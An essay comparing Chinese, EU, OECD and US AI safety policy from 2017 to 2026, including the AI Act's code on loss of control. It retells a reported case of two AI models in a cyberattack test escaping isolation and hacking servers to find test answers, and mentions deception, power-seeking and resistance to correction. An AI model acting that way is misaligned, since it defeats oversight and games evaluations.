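These English versions come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy. It translates the same Chinese word, *anquan*, as "safe" in the first passage and "secure" in the second. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also used both words for its translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. The title has only "security", but CSET's summary describes the subject as "security and safety standards". Chinese officials chose "safety" for the English name of their 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, although the committee that led the work sets standards for information security.

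### The State Council's plan of July 2017

The plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It made the government responsible for keeping AI's development within controllable limits, focusing first on employment and in the longer term on social ethics. Officials would hold designers accountable and supervise how people used the products, and by 2025 they would have ways to assess and control AI security.

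Some of the State Council's proposals were about accidents. It wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots first, because these were closest to wide use, and it wanted plans for emergencies in complex situations. It also wanted tougher penalties for data abuse and privacy violations, which are forms of misuse.

But the section on supervision begins with AI's effects on national security and state secrets. Elsewhere the drafters praised AI because it could help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and maintain social stability. They thought the state had to control AI and could also use it to control other things.

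The plan's closest reference to long-term misalignment is the phrase "robot alienation", which it lists among the major international problems that China would study with other countries. Chinese translators of Marx use the same word for alienation, *yihua*, to describe the process by which people's own creations come to dominate them. The phrase may therefore refer to robots turning against their makers, but the plan does not explain it. The plan also calls for research on combinations of people and machines whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but does not discuss how anyone would correct such a system.

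### The industry ministry's product targets

In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year plan to carry out the first part of the State Council's program. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the plan contains dozens of numerical targets and treats safety much as a manufacturer would. Under the plan, devices should cope with "complex, unexpected, and extreme conditions", much like the open world in the White House report, and independent testers should evaluate their reliability and safety. Drones should automatically avoid controlled airspace, and companies should share information about vulnerabilities in products such as smart cars.

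The targets were specific but not always clear. By 2020, the best Chinese systems for reading medical scans were supposed to detect more than 95 percent of common diseases, with false negatives below 1 percent. If both figures refer to sick patients, they are inconsistent, because missing fewer than 1 percent means detecting more than 99 percent. For face recognition in complex scenes, the ministry wanted correct results more than 90 percent of the time. A system could meet that target and still get nearly one face in ten wrong. The plan does not discuss what might happen to someone the police mistake for a fugitive.

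The plan does not mention general AI or loss of control. This omission means little, since the plan covered only three years and was about getting products to market.

### Two white papers of 2018

An institute under the same ministry published the first white paper, on technical standards, in January, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. More than 30 academic and industry organizations contributed, as the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of excerpts notes. Standards were important to Chinese policy because they covered ethics and security as well as technical compatibility. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) gives liability, bias and privacy as examples.

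The white paper calls for regulating and assessing AI systems that directly affect human safety and "may constitute threats to humans". That wording could cover both a superintelligent machine and a surgical robot with a faulty arm, but standards bodies could offer much more guidance on the robot.

The second white paper, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, was about AI and *anquan*. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders the word as "security" throughout the title and headings. CAICT traced AI's dangers to immature technology, such as algorithms that nobody can explain, and to malicious use. These roughly correspond to accidents and misuse in the American debate.

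The document also included risks to "political system security", such as those from AI's influence on public opinion. It counted AI as a source of security too, because AI could detect hackers, help censors review "harmful network content" and monitor public opinion. Effective censorship therefore counted as a contribution to AI security.

Their first recommendation, which shows the older meaning of *kekong* most clearly, is that China should aim for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end the "stranglehold" on the foundations of its AI industry. The danger here is a foreign supplier, so an algorithm that behaves unpredictably could still count as controllable if it is Chinese.

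The CAICT document showed awareness of the long-term debate. It mentioned the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list from a Future of Life Institute conference that includes several principles on superintelligence. It also recommended making AI more consistent with human values and avoiding an arms race. But it cited Asilomar only to show that people had always worried about AI, and it ultimately advised the government to guide public opinion and "reduce social anxiety" about accidents with immature products. This is a case of softening, since the document referred to the values of AI systems but not to the possibility that a system might resist correction.

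### Xi's remarks to the Politburo

On October 31, 2018, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who had advised the government on the 2017 plan, gave a presentation. State media published much less detail in English than in Chinese, so DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Chinese report was useful to foreign readers.

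Xi told officials to study and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and make sure AI was *anquan*, reliable and controllable. He also wanted the core technologies firmly in China's own hands. Bishop (2018), who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, took self-reliance to be the main message. The rest of the speech supports this reading, since it was largely about industry and research. But Xi mentioned the people's interests too when he spoke about risk, and Chinese-made chips would do little to protect people from a badly designed program.

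The remarks carried more authority than either white paper because they came from Xi. They were also vaguer, so officials could cite them in support of crash tests, censorship or subsidies for chip makers.

### The principles of 2019

The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 mention superintelligence by name. The last of the 15 principles, on long-term planning, encourages "continuous research on the potential risks of" augmented intelligence, general AI and superintelligence, and says that strategic designs should ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. The document does not explain what the risks are, but it clearly implies that research on them should already be under way, which sets it apart from the American report of 2016.

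Under another principle, on controlling risks, developers should make systems more robust, reliable and controllable. The English version resolves the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, by using "security" for data, "safety" for the system's surroundings, and both words for the system itself.

The Beijing AI Principles were only partly official. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city government backed the Beijing academy, but no ministry issued the principles, and nobody had to follow them.

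The national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry had set up that year, published eight principles in June. They were also voluntary, but closer to government policy. The fifth, *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"), is that AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and that developers should make them robust and hard to tamper with. This principle is almost entirely about how systems behave and has little to do with foreign suppliers.

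The eighth principle, on agile governance, calls for continuing research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI in the future. The Beijing text, published three weeks earlier, has similar wording but uses the word "superintelligence". The overlap may not be a coincidence, since Zeng Yi led the work on the Beijing principles and also sat on the national committee. The committee kept the request for research but made its subject easier to misread, because "more advanced" AI could also mean a slightly better self-driving car. The same month, China endorsed the G20's AI principles.

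That October, the standards paper that CSET translated raised more technical worries that algorithms might show emergent behavior, which would make them even harder to understand, and that autonomy might lead to self-improvement. The American research plan had also treated self-improvement as a safety problem.

### Accidents, misuse or the state's control

The documents differ in what needs control, who should control it, and what the danger is:

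| Document | What needs control | Who should control it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | AI's development and social effects | Central government, with help from companies | Unemployment, abuse of data, threats to stability and national security |
| Industry ministry plan, 2017 | Products | Manufacturers and independent testers | Errors, breakdowns and hackers |
| White paper on standards, 2018 | Systems that affect people's safety | Standards bodies and assessors | Physical harm |
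| White paper on security, 2018 | Algorithms, data, chips and online information | Government, companies and assessors | Immature technology, malicious users and foreign suppliers |
| Xi's remarks, 2018 | AI and its core technologies | Party and government | Harm to the people or national security, foreign dependence |
| Eight principles, 2019 | AI systems | Developers, users and regulators | Opaque or unreliable systems, tampering |

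Descriptions of products and systems focus mostly on accidents. The documents with the most authority, the State Council's plan and Xi's remarks, put the state's control over technology and its effects on society first. Misuse is most prominent in the CAICT paper and is rarely the main subject elsewhere. State control is therefore probably the best description of what the leadership meant by "safe and controllable" between 2017 and 2019, with accidents among the things such control would prevent. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a similar tension in Chinese AI policy since 2017, between the wish for control and for growth.

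Researchers still disagree about how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety overlap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on "AI safety and security", which Singer saw as evidence that developers in both countries wanted similar safeguards against catastrophic risks. Sheehan argues that the vague official term has begun to include concerns about human survival. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disagrees, citing what the government actually requires of companies.

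Before launching a chatbot, a Chinese company has to file it with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards. The standards that took effect in November 2025 list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. One set of sample questions, produced partly by an organization that helped draft the standards, classifies democratization in Taiwan as "undermining national unity". When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, two recommended none and instead praised the government's efforts.

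An early draft of the technical document behind these standards mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard did not. The long-term risks disappeared as the text gained authority, which supports the China Media Project's view. But chatbots produce text, which the Chinese state was censoring long before they existed, so the order of the 31 risks is good evidence of what officials feared from chatbots and weaker evidence of what they feared from AI that controls machines or writes software.

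### From the Politburo to the kill switch

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, where Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" AI system, in CSET's translation. The Chinese phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), means that China can control the technology independently, and Xi used it in connection with chips and basic software. English-speaking engineers might misread it as AI that controls itself. The official summary also referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, which the newsletter AI Safety in China identified as a first for the Chinese government.

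Meanwhile, the meaning of *anquan kekong* was shifting toward control of AI systems themselves. The first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a toolbox rather than a law. The framework sorts risks into three types. Inherent risks come from the technology, such as biased data. Application risks come from its use, such as deepfakes or help with nuclear weapons. Derivative risks are indirect effects, such as job losses and students who stop thinking for themselves. The framework puts loss of control in the third group, as an extreme case in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

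Both the placement and the description are odd, because Soares and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the system's goal. The danger therefore belongs with the inherent risks and does not depend on self-awareness.

The framework's second version, of September 2025, still mentions self-awareness but is more practical. It includes kill switches, a way to restore earlier versions of a model, and more than 30 safety measures for different stages of a system's life. According to the state newspaper China Daily, it also adds a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and lists ultimate human control and value alignment among the fundamentals of trustworthy AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity, said the new principle was meant to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and to guard against runaway risks to human survival. The State Council had used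 nearly the same words in 2017, but they now plainly referred to machines that people might be unable to stop. The framework remains a technical document without the force of law.

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The second of his four main points was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure *anquan kekong*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

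A week later, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an explanation of how control might be lost, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan [钟言], "Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026). It began with a recent incident at OpenAI. The company was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks, and had cut them off from the internet. The models broke out through a security flaw, worked out that the model-sharing company Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and hacked its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

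Zhong then retold Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the earth into paper clips because making them is its only goal. Zhong concluded that an AI system may eventually do something unsafe even if everything it says is safe, since it can combine hundreds of small steps in ways its designers never imagined. This is a good objection to the chatbot standards, which mostly check what models say. Zhong did not raise it against those standards, and instead blamed the incident on America's market-led approach.

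The journal itself went further on November 16. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) discussed deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then described a danger as "even more alarming": frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

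jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some readers thought it might be only the journal's own view and not a change of policy. They also disagreed about *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which can mean an intelligence explosion in Bostrom's sense or, more loosely, a burst of progress. The warning survives either translation, because the unexpected goals and the threat to survival are in the same sentence.

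Qing's recommendations are milder. They call for governments to draw red lines, build systems for monitoring and emergency response, and keep AI under human control at all times. But because rival countries do not trust each other, Qing advised them to cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and did not include loss of control. Postponing that subject until trust has grown makes sense only if there is time to wait, and Qing had just written that the first signs of loss of control were already visible.

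## The European Union's expert guidelines: technical robustness and safety

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that called it essential for people to have control over intelligent machines "at all times". The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation. The Commission could refuse, but it had to give reasons. The resolution passed easily, though the published counts differ. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 votes to 123, while the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the procedure, gives 451 to 138.

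### A recital loses its warning

Most of the resolution is about who should pay when a robot causes damage. The members doubted that existing law could deal with a robot that learns from its own experience and behaves in ways its maker could not foresee. They wanted a register of advanced robots and a "black box" in each one to record the logic behind its decisions. The annex contains a model license under which designers should include kill switches.

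The resolution opens with recitals, which give the European Parliament's reasons and impose no obligations. One mentions the possibility that AI could "surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term. An earlier draft from the Parliament's legal affairs committee was much more alarming. It said this might happen "within the space of a few decades" and, if people did not prepare, could threaten "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps the survival of the species.

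The committee's working group delivered its draft on May 31, 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a European Parliament study for the committee. The milder sentence was already in the committee's final report of January 27, 2017, the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, so the change came before the full Parliament voted. The committee had removed the forecast's date and its references to loss of control and a threat to survival. The remaining forecast gives readers no particular reason to worry, which makes this an unusually clear case of softening. The resolution kept a request for research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of robotics and AI.

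The Commission published its own AI strategy in April 2018. Its three pillars were more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. None was about machines that surpass people. Under the third pillar, the Commission promised ethics guidelines on topics such as fairness, safety and transparency, and asked outside experts to write them.

### The expert group

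The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for two documents, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. Smuha, the group's coordinator, describes this mandate in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The group had 52 members. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including industry associations. They counted only four experts in ethics, and ten organizations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organization BEUC, told them that industry had too much influence and that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The group also included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk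 with Price and Rees, to represent worries about very capable AI.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on December 18. The draft received more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final version on April 8, 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final version, which was voluntary like the draft, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

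The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, with robustness and safety as separate items. The group defined safety as ensuring that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do" without harming people, resources or the environment. The final guidelines have seven requirements, and the second, "technical robustness and safety", combines the two. Under this requirement, which frames safety almost entirely as avoiding accidents, developers should prevent risks, and their systems should reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm.

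### The requirement applied to a triage tool

The requirement has four parts, and an assessment list at the end of the guidelines has questions for developers about each one. The draft had promised examples of how the list would work for particular uses of AI, but the final version does not include them. As an example, suppose a hospital triage program reads the age, symptoms, pulse and temperature of everyone who arrives at the emergency department and decides who should see a doctor first.

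The first part is resilience to attack and security. Developers have to say whether they considered different kinds of attack, including corrupted data, and whether they checked how the system behaves in unexpected situations. For the triage tool, they should therefore consider a hacker who changes patients' scores, and a chemical spill that brings in 60 people with symptoms that are new to the tool. Another question is whether someone could use the technology to cause harm, and the list includes not deploying a system as one possible precaution.

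The second part, the fallback plan and general safety, covers what happens when something goes wrong. A system might switch from statistical predictions to fixed rules, or ask a person before continuing. The hospital could go back to the written scale its nurses used before. Developers have to say whether they set thresholds for switching and tested the plan. Testing matters because nurses who have not used the old scale for two years may have forgotten it.

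Under the same heading, the group wrote that safety measures should depend on a system's capabilities, and that developers should test those measures in advance if the system or "the development process" could pose particularly high risks. This advice would have been of little use to an emergency department in 2019 and fits very capable systems, which might do harm before release, much better. The American guidance on automated cars had nothing similar.

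The third part is accuracy, and its most useful question is what level and definition of accuracy the system needs. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients are critically ill. A tool that tells everyone to wait is right about 980 of them, so it is 98 percent accurate. A second tool finds 18 of the 20 but wrongly moves 80 other people to the front of the line. It is only 91.8 percent accurate, but a hospital would prefer it. A developer who answered the question carefully would count missed emergencies separately. When some errors are unavoidable, the guidelines also call for systems to indicate how likely those errors are.

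The last part is reliability and reproducibility. A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, and a reproducible one behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. The developers of the triage tool should test it on night shifts, on children and in other hospitals. They also have to say whether they have a strategy for checking that the system meets its "goals, purposes and intended applications".

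### What the list would miss

A tool could do well on most of these questions and still be dangerous. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project that had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true of the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A triage tool that learned this pattern might make those patients wait.

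Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem if the test records came from the same hospitals, since the prediction would be correct for those records. The tool would give the same answer every time, and no hacker would be involved. Its objective would be wrong because the hospital needs to know who will die *without* prompt treatment, while the records show who died after receiving whatever treatment the doctors chose. The question about goals and purposes could reveal this, but only if someone had already noticed the difference. The transparency requirement might help more. Caruana's colleagues found the pattern because one of their methods produced rules people could read.

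The list also sets no pass marks. Developers assess themselves, and one who defined accuracy badly could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether they had defined it. The group knew that a list could encourage this, and warned in the draft that trustworthy AI is "not about ticking boxes". Organizations tried out the list until December 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020.

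Another requirement, on human agency and oversight, includes a question about a stop button. The developer of a triage tool can answer it easily, because a nurse can ignore the screen or unplug the tool. The developer does not have to consider whether the system would have a reason to prevent that.

### How the long-term passage shrank

The December draft discussed systems that might escape human control. Its section on "critical concerns" ends with a passage on potential longer-term concerns. The group opened the passage by warning that it had been "highly controversial" and that the members had not reached agreement. Its three examples are artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

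The footnotes explain the worry behind each example. If conscious machines are possible, people might cause them a large amount of suffering. Machines that made their own moral judgments would make it harder to hold people responsible. According to the footnote on general AI, a system that builds its own successors "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guarantees that its goals would survive the process.

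That footnote is more specific than anything in the White House report. But like the American research plan, it covers only the risk that a system's goals will drift, and omits the risk that a system will resist attempts to correct its goal.

The final version changed the passage in several ways:

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | An example in the main text, with a footnote on how it might lose its values | Named in a footnote, without an explanation |
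| How seriously to take it | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | Some members see it as a long-term concern, and "many others believe these to be unrealistic" |
| What to do | Invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | Carry out "regular assessments of these topics" |

A short paragraph of the section remains in the main text, although Klöver and Fanta reported that only the footnote had survived. It keeps the argument that the possible impact is high enough to justify assessing these concerns regularly. But it no longer explains what might go wrong, and it does not assign anyone to carry out the assessments.

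Both versions also include the reassurance that today's AI needs trained scientists and engineers to "precisely specify its targets", although the pneumonia project had them too.

### Metzinger's account and the replies

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, gave the fullest public account of how the text changed. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They organized workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI whose nature is hidden. In an op-ed for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger added AI that people can no longer understand and control.

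Metzinger said that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair, gently asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. Metzinger (2019) complained about this in a presentation at the European Parliament three weeks before the final version came out. The public draft had already used the milder term "critical concerns", so the industry members seem to have won much of this argument before outsiders could comment.

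Extracts from the op-ed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* call the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and say they ignore long-term risks, but also call them the best in the world on the subject. Metzinger's larger charge was "ethics washing", which he described to Times Higher Education as cultivating debates about ethics to delay regulation. Haggstrom (2019) agreed with most of this in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He was not a neutral observer, because he had worked with Metzinger on some of the text the group did not use.

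Metzinger's explanation fits the red lines better than the long-term passage. Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest objections to that passage came from two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay for *Aeon* that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but so implausible that worrying about them distracted people from real problems. That view would have given him good reason to object to the passage, whatever industry wanted. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association Digitaleurope as one of the people who had the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

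The final text partly answers Metzinger's complaint to Klöver and Fanta that it no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. It states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests. It adds that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if they cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off. These are real limits, although a company can dispute what dignity requires much more easily than whether it is scoring citizens. The group had also reserved regulation for its second document, which recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals in June 2019.

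### What became law

The Commission set out its ideas for regulation in a white paper in February 2020. Two ethicists from the expert group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. One of the Act's recitals refers to the group's seven requirements, including technical robustness and safety.

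Several of the red lines later became law. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live face recognition in public places. A rule with a later starting date requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military uses.

The robustness requirement became Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It applies to high-risk systems, and the Act names triage systems for emergency patients as an example. Most of the four parts survive:

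- **Resilience to attack:** Providers have to protect systems against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data, where appropriate.
- **Fallback plan:** Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- **Accuracy:** Providers have to reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions for use.
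- **Reliability:** Systems have to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but the article does not mention reproducibility.

Article 15 also requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose the triage tool gives a patient a low-urgency score. The doctors trust the score, order fewer tests and find no serious illness. If the tool learns from that record, this reinforces a judgment that nobody properly checked. Under Article 14, providers must also design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation complacency and can stop the system safely.

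These rules measure a system against its intended purpose. This works well for a triage tool but poorly for a model that people can use for almost anything. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Parliament and member states added one after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022.

### Loss of control in the rules for general-purpose models

The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The companies must test these models, including by attacking them, and then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A recital lists the risks lawmakers had in mind, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

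Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, after consulting companies, researchers and others. The code lists four systemic risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its possible causes, according to the code, include deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and "resistance to goal modification".

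That last phrase describes the worry of Soares and colleagues. Many members of the expert group had called general AI unrealistic. Six years later, companies had to explain how they would keep control of their models.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but signing it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Each signatory proposes its own limit in advance for how much of each risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. The code therefore goes further than the assessment list, under which a developer could release a system whatever its answers to the questions were.

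The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Article 15 was due to apply to triage tools on the same day in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states backed a new date of December 2, 2027. The EU's rules on loss of control therefore came into effect before its rules on the accuracy of triage tools.

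## How "trustworthy AI" became the umbrella term in 2019

The European expert group put "trustworthy AI" in the title of its draft guidelines in December 2018. By August 2019, the word "trustworthy" had also appeared in an American executive order, a recommendation adopted by 42 countries, the G20's AI principles and an American plan for technical standards.

"Trustworthy" already had a meaning in computing. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Research Council, applied it to networks that do what people require of them, and nothing else, despite accidents, mistakes and attacks. Officials in 2019 used it more broadly, to cover fairness and transparency as well as safety. They also had a commercial reason to want trustworthy AI, since people might not buy or use systems they distrusted.

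President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), on February 11. The order sets out five principles, most of them about staying ahead of other countries. Under the fourth, the United States must foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties, privacy and American values "in order to fully realize the potential" of the technology. The order mentions safety only in connection with testing, deployment and access to federal data. It uses "trustworthy" once, without defining it, when it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan for standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

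### Who wrote the OECD principles

The most influential text of the year came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. Its expert group of more than 50 members met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to outline principles that would foster what the OECD called "trust in and adoption of AI".

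Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. The OECD's list of participants includes government officials, trade unionists, staff from IBM and Microsoft, and Marc Rotenberg, the director of EPIC. Two officials from the European Commission took part, so the group would have known about the European guidelines. The group also included Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind, two companies that were trying to build general AI. Nobody represented MIRI, the Future of Life Institute or the Oxford and Cambridge centers that had written to the British committees.

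An OECD committee turned the group's work into a draft recommendation and approved it in March. Ministers adopted it in Paris on May 22. The OECD (2019) announced that all 36 of its members had signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By the end of 2023 the recommendation had 46 adherents. It is not legally binding, but adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry it out.

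The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on June 8 and 9 and attached the OECD's principles to their statement. This brought in China and India, which had not signed the OECD text. The G20 (2019) "supports" the principles for people who build and use AI, but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, a diplomatic phrase that avoids a commitment. The ministers' own list of challenges from AI covers changes in the labor market, privacy, security, ethics, digital divides and the need for AI skills. Safety is not on that list, though it is in the attached principles.

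### What principle 1.4 asked for

The OECD's principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", had three clauses in 2019. Under the first, AI systems should "function appropriately" throughout their lifecycle and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions.

Suppose a company sells an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs, for hobbyists who list the species they have seen. In normal use, someone takes a clear picture of a whole mushroom. Foreseeable use also includes photographing mushrooms at dusk, or in countries whose species the app wasn't trained on. A foreseeable misuse is relying on the app to decide what to eat, even though the company warns against it. Adverse conditions might include a hacker changing the reference pictures.

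"Misuse" is broader here than the deliberate harm that Amodei and colleagues called abuse, because the person with a basket of mushrooms means no harm. Product safety law similarly requires a ladder manufacturer to consider that people will stand on the top step, even if a label tells them not to. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a page explaining the principle, points out that consumer protection law already identifies unreasonable risks, and leaves governments to determine how far that law applies to AI. The word "unreasonable" allows for some mistakes, so the app can sometimes confuse two harmless species, but it should not call a death cap edible.

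The second clause is about traceability, which means that developers and operators should be able to trace a system's datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyze its results and answer questions about them. The OECD distinguishes this from explainability. After a poisoning, an explanation of the app's answer might show that it relied on the color of the mushroom's cap, while the records might show that hundreds of mislabeled photographs came from one website and that nobody had checked them. The company does not necessarily have to keep the photographs, but it should know where they came from and how it cleaned the data.

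The third clause calls for systematic risk management in every phase of the lifecycle. Suppose people send the app a million photographs a year, and it confuses harmless species with each other 50,000 times and calls two of the 100 death caps edible. A company that manages risk will work on the two death cap errors first. The clause lists the risks as "privacy, digital security, safety and bias", so safety is one of four risks even in the principle on safety.

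The principle is broad enough to cover long-term misalignment, since a system that prevented people from correcting it would not be functioning appropriately. It also covers design and testing, whereas the rules for cars focused on public roads. But all the conditions it names concern how people use a system or what happens to it, and none suggests checking what goals the system is pursuing.

The OECD's definition of an AI system made that omission easier to overlook. The 2019 version described a system that works toward "a given set of human-defined objectives", which barely covers a system that has picked up an objective nobody gave it. In November 2023 the OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives", which fits today's language models better.

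### NIST's plan for standards

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards, submitted its plan on August 9, one day before the deadline. A technical standard is an agreed document that gives rules or characteristics for repeated use. For example, NIST had developed standard tests for rescue robots, which let buyers compare models. American agencies mostly rely on the private sector to write standards, and then contribute to them or use them.

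NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) identifies nine areas for AI standards. Safety is one, and trustworthiness is another, which also includes safety, along with accuracy, explainability, resiliency, reliability, objectivity and security. Trustworthiness was the only area with no standards available yet. According to NIST, standards for AI safety were also at an early stage and needed more research.

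The caution was reasonable, since a standard that specifies the wrong test can give buyers false confidence and discourage better methods. NIST also described trust as a key to faster adoption of AI, and wrote that it was ultimately up to "system owners and users" to decide which risks to accept, within existing laws and policies. That works for a factory owner who buys a robot arm and fences it off, but less well when most of the people at risk are neither owners nor users.

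### What the OECD added in 2024

When ministers revised the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2024, they added a clause to principle 1.4. Under the new clause, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour".

In a report to its council, the OECD (2024) said it proposed the clause "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a major topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The word "safely" was not in the proposal but appears in the final version. The addition makes sense, because suddenly switching off a system that runs a water treatment plant could also hurt people.

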